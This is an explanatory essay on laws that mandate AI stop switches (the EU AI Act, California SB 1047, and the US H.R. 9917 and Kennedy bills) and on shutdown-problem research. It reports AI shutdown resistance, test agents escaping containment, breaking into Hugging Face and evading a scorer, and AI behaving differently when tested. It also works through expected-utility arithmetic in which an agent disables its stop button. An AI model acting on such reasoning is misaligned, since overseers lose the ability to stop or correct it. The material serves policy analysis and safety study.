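# Whether laws that require an AI stop switch assume the AI will accept being stopped

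## The argument and the terms it uses

A stop mandate is a legal duty to ensure that people can stop an AI system. The European Union's AI Act contains one for systems it classes as high-risk, and South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services". In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

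Researchers have spent more than ten years on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable, goal-pursuing agent that is useful and also shuts down when told to. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) drew on a review of roughly 130 sources and found real engineering progress but no robust solution. Lawmakers are therefore demanding stoppable systems that researchers cannot promise, which has prompted an objection to the laws.

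### Four steps and a reply

The objection runs like this:

1. The law requires that people be able to stop the system.
2. A stop works only if the system does not defeat it.
3. Nothing guarantees that a capable system will not defeat it.
4. So the law assumes what it should secure.

The news outlet Semafor summarized the argument in the week of the American bill, writing that companies would have to keep the ability to shut their models down but that clever models can take steps to resist.

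The reply is that the legal duty falls on a company rather than on the AI, that the stop acts on machines, accounts and network connections whatever the AI is inclined to do, and that the systems lawmakers now regulate do not seriously resist being stopped.

Both sides can accept the first step, though the laws behind it vary considerably. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

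The second step looks like a truism, but it contains the main disagreement. A system may leave a stop undefeated because it has no tendency to interfere or because it has no way to interfere, just as a dog may stay in a garden because it is trained to or because there is a fence. The objection has force if stopping an AI system depends on something like the dog's training. People who answer that a stop acts on machines think it is enough to leave the system no way to interfere.

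Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the shutdown problem its usual form in *Corrigibility*. They argued that a smarter-than-human agent might find ways around limits that looked solid to its makers, and they thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Perez, a law professor, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same line of research. He argues that if engineers cannot ensure from inside the agent that it will stop, the stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Part of the disagreement is that Soares and colleagues were writing about systems that reach or surpass human general intelligence, while Perez wants rules that a regulator could apply to agents already in use.

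The third step claims only that there is no guarantee an AI will accept being stopped, and a sponsor of the American bill comes close to granting this. In an opinion article, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu writes that models become better able to break free of their controls as they become more capable. People who say that present systems do not seriously resist do not dispute the third step, but deny that it matters yet. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that the case for expecting resistance needs substantial further assumptions, for instance about what other goals an agent has and how it weighs them, and that the experimental evidence is thin. However, he is disputing a stronger claim than the objection makes, that it is difficult to design competent agents that will shut down when their actions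 would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. His doubts about that claim are compatible with the third step.

The two sides also interpret the same events differently. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models. Perez takes this as a sign that AI systems now act strategically against controls outside the laboratory. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of the bill, says it was "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". As Perez recounts the episode, the agents evaded their confinement and tried to get around an automated scorer. This is direct evidence about whether containment works, but weaker evidence about whether the agents would have defied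 an order to stop.

One objection to the fourth step is that the duty falls on a company. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that current law imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so a stop mandate has to bind someone else. A law that orders a company to have an ability need not assume that the ability already exists. Perez's history of legal stopping powers gives the example of Congress requiring interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes in 1893, which was an order to change the trains. But a rule about brakes cannot make a train stop in less distance than physics allows, and Perez concedes a similar limit for AI, writing that if engineers cannot build a reliable stop into the agent, "law cannot create that capability by declaration". The objection therefore succeeds only if the company can comply in some way other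 than building the stop into the agent.

### What there is to stop

An AI model is a program, built largely by automated learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. The learning produces a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and running it to produce outputs is called inference. One company can run many copies of the same weights at once, on many machines, for different customers.

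An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts over several steps and works with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or handing tasks to other agents. Perez distinguishes the model from the software that carries out its requests. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and ordinary software with access to the email account sends the message. Similarly, a model's written refusal to shut down has no effect until a program executes it. A person can therefore halt the agent without changing the model, by revoking the software's password, closing its account or cutting its connection.

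"Stopping the AI" can then mean at least three things.

The smallest kind of stop is to end inference for one running copy, so that it produces nothing further. The weights are untouched, and anyone with access to them can start another copy a second later. Work that the copy has already passed on may also continue. According to *Human Control* (2023), a paper on formal definitions of shutdown, switching a system off is ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents, and dangerous if it is running an electricity network. Some commercial products work at this scale. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

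A larger stop withdraws a service. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These were the same model, offered to the public with filters and to a small group of cyber-defenders with some of the filters lifted. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both products from everyone. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The stop worked, but it only cut off access to the model. The weights survived, and the public version was back in service worldwide by July 1.

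Stopping every copy is harder, because it means reaching everyone who holds the weights. A company can do this if it alone holds them and guards them well, but nobody can do it for an open-weight model, which anyone may download. A capable agent might also copy itself to servers its developer does not know about. The American bill seems to have been written with this in mind, since the events that could trigger an emergency order include a system's unauthorized access to its own weights, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

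The Hugging Face episode shows that a stop can work at one scale but not at the others. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it on its own systems without knowing where it came from, but it could not stop the copies that another company was running. About 1,200 agents had taken part in the test, about 700 of them in the attack, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to them four days later.

### Corrigibility, shutdownability, resistance

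A system is corrigible if it lets its makers correct, change or stop it and does not work against them. Soares and colleagues divided corrigibility into four parts. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' power to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

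Shutdownability is the narrower requirement that a system shut down when told to, and not prevent, provoke or escape the order. The definition includes "provoke" because Soares and colleagues worried that an agent with too much to gain from shutdown might do harm deliberately to get its button pressed. Thorstad drops this condition from his own version, since an agent whose actions are about to cause a catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it.

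Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses "shutdownable" more loosely, for any agent that shuts down when we want it to. He contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with an imagined agent called "Robot". MuZero does not know that people could switch it off and could do nothing about it if it did, so whether it stops depends only on people. Robot knows about its off-switch, pursues a goal and can disable the switch, so whether it stops depends partly on what it wants, or acts as if it wants. The theorems about the shutdown problem concern agents like Robot, and much of the argument over stop mandates depends on how closely the agents now on sale resemble it.

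Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which a system prevents, delays or escapes its own shutdown, whatever the cause. An agent may get past a shutdown script because staying in operation serves its goals, or because its instructions required it to finish a task without making clear whether finishing or shutting down took priority. Both are resistance, though clearer instructions might prevent only the second. A lack of resistance, such as MuZero's, does not establish that a system is shutdownable.

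### Ability, feature and disposition

The phrase "kill switch" runs together three things that can each exist without the others.

A company's ability to stop a system depends on its organisation. The company needs people who notice the trouble, someone with authority to decide, and a working stop path, which is the chain of people, software and hardware that carries out the order. A design feature, such as a button or a command that revokes credentials, is one piece of equipment on that path. A system's disposition not to interfere is its own tendency not to obstruct a stop.

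Perez gives an example of a stop feature that went unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The escalator had no disposition to accept or resist being stopped. Anthropic's June withdrawal was the reverse case, because the company had the ability without a special button and exercised it by cutting off access. Disposition can also be separate from the feature and the ability. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent accepted being stopped too readily, and this gave its owner no more control.

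Researchers on the shutdown problem usually distinguish between a system's stop feature and its disposition to accept being stopped. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and separately requires that the rest of the system have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI system that can prevent its own shutdown to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them, by legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues. The employer has a dismissal procedure and every right to use it, but the employee works against it.

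Stop features also differ in how much they depend on the AI's disposition. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) concerns switches that act only through what an agent reads, such as text on a web page, and these work only if the agent responds to the text by halting. Revoking a password does not depend on the agent's response, provided the agent has no other way in. An escape therefore usually depends on both the agent and its surroundings. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) offers a way to separate how strongly the agent tends to attempt something outside its permitted scope from how readily its surroundings let the attempt through. It draws on 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations, and identifies what incident reports would have to record to distinguish the two.

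Stop mandates mostly require abilities and features, such as a "stop" button or a technical capability, while the shutdown problem is about whether the AI is disposed to accept being stopped. The objector therefore has to show that the required ability cannot exist without that disposition. The defender cannot simply count on the company to stop the AI. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the American bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven firms. Even a willing firm is not much better off than an unwilling one if it has a poor way of stopping its AI.

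### Judging a stop law

The first things to check in the wording of any particular law are which systems it covers, whom it binds, and whether it requires an ability, a feature or a disposition. Even the scale of the stop may be uncertain. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) found it unclear in the debate over American proposals who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

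The next two questions are about the AI systems. The first is whether a capable, goal-directed system would accept being stopped, or whether its goals would give it a reason to interfere. The second is whether the systems that companies run today resist being stopped. Tests may not show this reliably, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The answers help determine whether a company could meet its legal duty if the system does not cooperate, and at which scale of stopping. If it could not, or if nobody knows, should the law require the developer to prove before release that people can stop the system? What evidence should satisfy a regulator, given that the developer has a strong interest in showing that they can?

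## Reading what a stop law demands

Suppose one law tells a company to fit a stop button, and another tells it to be able to stop its system. The company satisfies the button law as soon as the button exists. It breaks the other if the system can get round the button. How much a stop mandate takes for granted about the AI therefore depends on its operative words, and five questions help in reading them:

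1. Whom does the clause bind?
2. What must they be able to stop?
3. When does the duty begin?
4. Does the clause mention the system's own behaviour?
5. What proof must anyone give that the stop works?

The objection that stop laws assume an AI willing to be stopped is best judged by what a law requires of the system's behaviour and what proof it requires. If companies have to show that the stop works under bad conditions, the law may be sound even though the legislature never thought about resistance. If nobody has to check, the law may be weak even if it describes resistance in detail.

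### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The requirement applies to providers, roughly the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

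The person who can press the stop button usually works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer. So the provider must give each deployer a way to halt the system that deployer is running. Article 14 does not require the provider to be able to halt every copy at once.

The legal category "high-risk" has little to do with how capable a system is. It covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. A powerful general-purpose agent falls under Article 14 only when someone builds it into a high-risk use, such as a tool for screening job applicants. The agents that worry researchers on the shutdown problem could therefore operate in Europe without any duty under Article 14.

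The duty does not apply yet, either. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

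Article 14 contains nothing about a system that obstructs its own stop button. The closest it comes is requiring that oversight be commensurate with, among other things, the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that acts for hours on its own should need more oversight than a program that ranks applications. Recital 73, in the explanatory preamble, goes further. It calls for oversight measures that, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and is responsive to its human operator. The drafters were evidently aware that a system might override its limits. A recital does not create a duty on its own, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so a regulator arguing that a button the system can disable is not a "stop" button would probably start with Recital 73.

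Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it does little to fill this gap. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples are attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. An AI system that interferes with its own shutdown is not a third party, so paragraph 5 covers only outside attackers. The provider would still have to guard against an outsider planting text that tells an agent to ignore a stop command.

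Paragraph 4 of Article 15 is a better candidate, because it concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system itself, and a learned tendency to get past shutdown commands is arguably such a fault. But the paragraph is mainly about systems that keep performing properly when something goes wrong, so it is hard to derive a duty to stop from it. Its mention of "fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve robustness leaves some room for the argument.

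Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must test it and complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Article 14 does not require the test to include pressing the stop button while the system is trying to finish a task.

### California's "full shutdown"

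California's legislature passed a different kind of stop mandate in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to developers of very large models, mainly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so it never took effect. He objected, among other things, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use. The bill is still a useful comparison because its drafters answered two of the five questions more carefully than most.

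Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to implement the capability to promptly carry out a full shutdown. A stop duty that begins at sale leaves out the months in which a company trains a model and tests it internally, when the model may already have tools and network access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal test.

The bill also defined "full shutdown" as ending the training of the covered model, its operation, and the operation of every derivative of it, such as a version that someone had adapted with further training. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had a matching duty to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such models. This meant that a second company, with no stake in the model, would also be able to stop it.

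But the definition covered only models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. This was fair, since a developer cannot answer for what runs on a stranger's server. It also meant that even the fullest stop in the bill did not cover the hardest case, a copy of the weights that has left the developer's control.

The shutdown clause did not mention a system's own conduct, which appeared only in the definition of a safety incident. That definition included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and the escape of a model's weights. The developer had to write a safety protocol describing when it would carry out a full shutdown, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to examine its compliance. The audit would presumably have covered the shutdown capability, giving an outsider a reason to look at the switch before an emergency.

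### Kennedy's emergency button

On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the US Senate to take up his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to move.

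Kennedy said the bill would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The duty falls on developers that sell models, and they, not the government, would decide when to use the switch. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that the switches would let laboratories shut down any AI agent that got out of control "at a moment's notice". Kennedy called the bill imperfect but necessary.

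Paul objected to the scope, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. A good definition of "advanced" would partly answer him, and a computing threshold like California's would not cover the prescription software.

Kennedy's reason for the bill was his worry that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, could in the worst case produce a model beyond effective human control. A switch that the model's owner presses is an odd remedy for that case unless it works without the model's cooperation. In the remarks A News reported, Kennedy proposed no test of whether it does.

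### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act binds

The most detailed American text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The text Lieu published is dated July 13, but press accounts of the bill as introduced give the same thresholds, triggers and penalties.

The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 90 days from enactment to issue a rule that binds "covered entities". A covered entity is a company that operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offers that technology to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology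 is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

The revenue condition is based on the previous year, so a firm that released its first large model in March would owe no duty until the next January at the earliest, however capable the model was. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, but that condition is in the definition of the company, not the definition of the technology. A company that qualifies through one popular product might therefore owe the duty for its unreleased models as well. The text supports either reading, and the regulator would have to choose.

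It is also unclear whether the definitions cover a company that only posts model weights for download, since it does not obviously offer them through an interface or a hosted service. The Secretary would have to review the definitions every year and consider, among other factors, how companies make model weights available, so a later rule could bring such companies in. That rule could not enable them to recall copies already downloaded.

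### What the company must be able to do

The central duty is to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the technology down. This duty requires an ability, whereas the EU's comes closer to requiring a feature. No particular button would satisfy the central duty, and a company could meet it without one, as Anthropic's June withdrawal showed.

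Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, a duty to bring something about, from an obligation of means, a duty to make proper efforts towards it. "Maintain a technical capability" reads like an obligation of result, since a company that tried hard and failed would still lack the capability. The company's effort matters when the Secretary sets the fine, because good faith and culpability are among the factors.

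The bill defines nine terms, but not "shut down". The term must mean more than stopping inference, because the drafters listed both. It cannot mean deleting the model, because a company under an emergency order has to preserve the weights. It most likely means taking the model completely out of operation while keeping the weights in storage, so that the company could reverse the shutdown. Unlike California's list, the bill's list does not include training.

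Public summaries make the required capability sound broader than it is. The press release from Congressman Ted Lieu describes a duty to be able to throttle a system, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds the ability to cut its computing power and to move dependent services to a backup. Under the text, the Secretary must only consider requiring these measures. They are meant to form a graduated response that matches the severity and immediacy of the risk and takes into account that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could consider all of this and then require only the four basic abilities.

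The regulator also would not have to specify how a good stop works. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would publish voluntary standards for shutting down covered systems, but these are due 90 days after the rule they would help companies follow. In the meantime, each company would decide what counts as a capability.

### Resistance as a trigger

Lieu and Moran's bill differs most from the European Act in how extensively it addresses AI systems that misbehave. The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four things. One is a system sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. Another is a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. A third is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million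 of economic damage. The last is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

The sabotage branch leaves open who does the sabotaging, while the concealment branch specifies that the technology itself does the concealing, so the difference in wording may be deliberate. An incident would be covered whether an employee, a hacker or an AI agent disabled the shutdown command. This wording is practical because in the first hours of an emergency nobody may know which of them was responsible, and because the government would not have to prove anything about the AI's motives.

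The drafters of this bill expected refusal and wrote that down several times, so the simplest version of the objection, that lawmakers forgot a clever system might refuse, is wrong about this bill. How they dealt with refusal is a separate question.

Suppose a company tells one of its agents to shut down and the agent rewrites the script that would have ended its process. This is a covered incident, and the company must report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Commerce Department and the head of US intelligence, the Secretary determines that the event is a covered incident and orders the company to stop inference. Homeland Security has no switch of its own, so the company must carry out the order with its own staff and servers, using the capability the bill told it to maintain. If the company can cut off the agent's machines, it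 could have done so on the first day without an order. If it can't, the order only adds a legal duty to do what the company has just failed to do.

The drafters thus made a system's resistance the trigger for an order to stop it, which the company must carry out with the same stop mechanism the system resisted. Such an order is useful when a company could stop its system and would rather not, perhaps because the system earns a lot of money, but it adds nothing if the system has actually defeated that mechanism.

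A fair reply is that a stop path usually has several parts, and an agent that has defeated one may be unable to defeat the others. For example, editing a shutdown script does not affect the power supply. An order could also push a frightened or divided company into using the drastic option it had been avoiding. And the duty to maintain the capability, read strictly, has no exception for uncooperative systems, because a company that can stop inference only when the model complies has no useful ability to stop it. On that reading the bill demands the right thing, but only an emergency would show whether a company has it.

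### Testing, orders and the 30-day cure

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming here means adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario contains the same exclusion.

The bill exempts structured tests from its reporting requirement for a good reason. Testers try to provoke a model's worst behaviour, and a company that had to file a federal report every time they succeeded might test less. But tests are also where a company is most likely to learn, before anyone gets hurt, that its model interferes with shutdown commands. Under this bill, a developer could see a model repeatedly sabotage its own shutdown in structured tests, report nothing to Homeland Security and still release the model.

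The exclusion also fits badly with an event the sponsors gave as a reason for the bill. Their press release mentions the Hugging Face break-in and says the bill addresses the problems the break-in caused. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A government lawyer could answer that an agent that has reached another company's computers is no longer in a controlled environment, so its conduct there is not red-teaming. The lawyer would still have to explain why that conduct is not "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

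The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after a covered incident, which may be a loss of control that injures no one. The order must be proportionate to the incident and may go as far as a complete shutdown. The sponsors' summary describes a broader power, over any system that can cause catastrophic harm. A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and the system's operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order.

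The bill requires only one check on whether a stop works, and it comes after a company confirms that it has obeyed. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary could presumably use a general power to investigate and subpoena documents to ask earlier how a company's stop path works, but nothing requires this. A company that tried to stop its system and failed would have nothing to confirm, so the duty to verify would not arise and the Secretary would have to rely on those discretionary powers.

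The drafters did guard against delay through the courts. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

The bill is more lenient about delays caused by technical defects. If a defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as never having happened. Such grace periods are ordinary for routine faults, but this one covers the whole section, including emergency orders. If Homeland Security orders a shutdown and the switch doesn't work, then on a plain reading the company has 30 days to repair it before any penalty can apply. A court might read the provision more narrowly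 in an emergency, though the text contains no exception.

The bill does not define "technical defect" either. If a model has learned to get past shutdown commands, a company could call that a defect and claim its 30 days to retrain the model. The 30 days start when the defect is discovered, and the bill does not require anyone to look for defects, so a company that has never tested its switch is no worse off under this provision than one that tests it every week.

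### No test before release

The published bill does not require companies to submit AI systems for testing before deployment, although 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with content from the campaign group ControlAI, tells callers that companies would have to "submit systems for mandatory testing before deployment". The word "testing" appears in the bill only where it excludes tests from the definition of an incident and where it defines red-teaming. Neither the sponsors' press release nor the summary in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* describes a pre-release testing requirement. That group's president, Brad Carson, says in the sponsors' release that nobody should deploy an advanced model "without a reliable off switch", but the bill would not make any switch a condition of release. Lieu is separately drafting what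 Broadband Breakfast calls a testing, auditing and disclosure bill, where a testing requirement would fit more naturally.

As of November 26, 2026, H.R. 9917 was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that month that Congress could pass it in the weeks before the new members take their seats. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Its sponsors would then be well placed to push for it. House Democrats, who won a majority in November, have elected Lieu to chair their caucus, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation. The sponsors could also change the wording in a new version.

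### The clauses compared

| Clause | Whom it binds | What they must be able to stop | When the duty begins | The system's own behaviour | Proof that the stop works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers of high-risk systems, for the benefit of deployers' staff | The system in use, bringing it to a safe state | Before sale or first use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not in the clause; Recital 73 mentions constraints the system cannot override | Testing and conformity assessment before sale, often by the provider itself |
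| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Nothing; the duty is to resist attacks | Same dates | Not covered; only "unauthorised third parties" | Same procedure |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of the largest models; operators of large computing clusters | Training, the model and its derivatives, if the developer controls them | Before training | In the definition of a safety incident, not in the shutdown clause | Written protocol, then a yearly independent audit |
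| AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy described it (blocked 2026) | Developers selling an advanced model in the US | The model | At sale | Kennedy's reason for the bill: a model beyond human control | None in his description |
| H.R. 9917, capability duty (in committee, November 2026) | Companies with a system costing over $100 million in computing and earning $500 million a year | Inference, user access, single accounts, the whole system | When the rule takes effect; the rule is due 90 days after enactment | Not in the clause | None before an incident; voluntary standards; 30 days to cure a defect |
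| H.R. 9917, emergency order | The same companies | Whatever the order specifies, in proportion to the incident | After the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | Sabotage, concealment and loss of control are triggers, except in tests | Company confirms; the Secretary then verifies |

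## Asking whether a capable system would accept being stopped

The drafters of H.R. 9917 expected that an AI system might sabotage an order to shut it down. That expectation comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose between options. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the reasoning with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can usually do more for its goal while it is running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, even if it has no survival instinct.

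Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 if someone stops it first, and it estimates a 30% chance of being stopped. If it leaves the stop button alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the button, it loses 1 point but is certain to finish, so it scores 9. An agent that maximises its expected score therefore disables the button.

These scores are utilities, numbers that represent how the agent ranks outcomes. Thornley suggests that readers who object to saying a machine "wants" something can take it to mean that the machine acts as if it wants it. "Prefers" and "believes" can be read the same way.

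### Paying the agent to stop

Soares and colleagues asked what utility function would make such an agent leave its button alone. They wanted one that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when its programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
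5. Otherwise it pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

Designers could give the agent some utility for shutting down on command, but the right amount is hard to choose. If stopping is worth 5 in the example, leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, still less than the 9 for disabling it. If stopping is worth 15, leaving the button alone is worth 11.5, but an agent that can get someone to press the button, again losing 1 to do so, would get 14. Soares and colleagues proved in general that too little utility for stopping gives the agent a reason to prevent the press, and too much gives it a reason to cause one.

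A reward of 10 for being stopped works, because the agent then scores 10 whether or not anyone stops it, and it would only lose a point by tampering to prevent or cause a stop. With a loss of 1 point for tampering, any reward between about 6.7 and 11.4 would work. That range narrows towards exactly 10 as the loss shrinks, and a capable agent may be able to tamper with very little loss.

Utility indifference is a technique for keeping this payment right, which Soares and colleagues adapted from work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors. The payment has to change as the agent's prospects change, since an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has a new reason to keep running. So for each action *a* that the agent might take, its utility for shutting down includes a correction:

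f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here U_N is the utility function for the agent's normal task, U_S is the one for shutting down, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts what it would have expected from shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this correction shuts down when the programmers press the button, and that it will not give up any part of its task, however small, to change the chance of a press.

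The corrected agent will also not sacrifice anything to keep the button working. Suppose it finds a quicker method that raises its score from 10 to 10.1 but overwrites the code connecting it to the button. The correction has removed any difference between stopping and carrying on, so the agent compares only the two scores and breaks the button. *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site and would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt on a shutdown command. This violates the fourth condition. A company with such an agent would have a stop button that does nothing, even though the agent never tried to resist anyone.

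The correction also leads the agent to plan as if nobody will press the button, which produces strange behaviour. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could also build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button would mean the coin landed heads. The agent assumes the button will stay unpressed, so it values the arm at 10 and builds it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent without access to its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets a bad outcome, so that people shut it down in those cases.

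They thought better reasoning about cause and effect might solve the coin problem, but they expected the neglected button to be harder to fix. They also doubted that penalties for tampering would help, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for kinds of tampering it doesn't cover. They found "shutdown" itself hard to define. An agent running a building site could endanger people nearby by stopping all work at once, while dismantling what it had built might take days. Article 14 of the EU Act partly addresses this by requiring a halt "in a safe state".

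### Making the agent unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach. It describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about what is best for them.

The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, they will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average and the robot waits.

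Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds for any robot that thinks the action might be good and might be bad, however confident it is that the action is good. The proof assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If the human errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10*e* from waiting, so it waits only if the human errs less than one time in a hundred. In this example the robot waits only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

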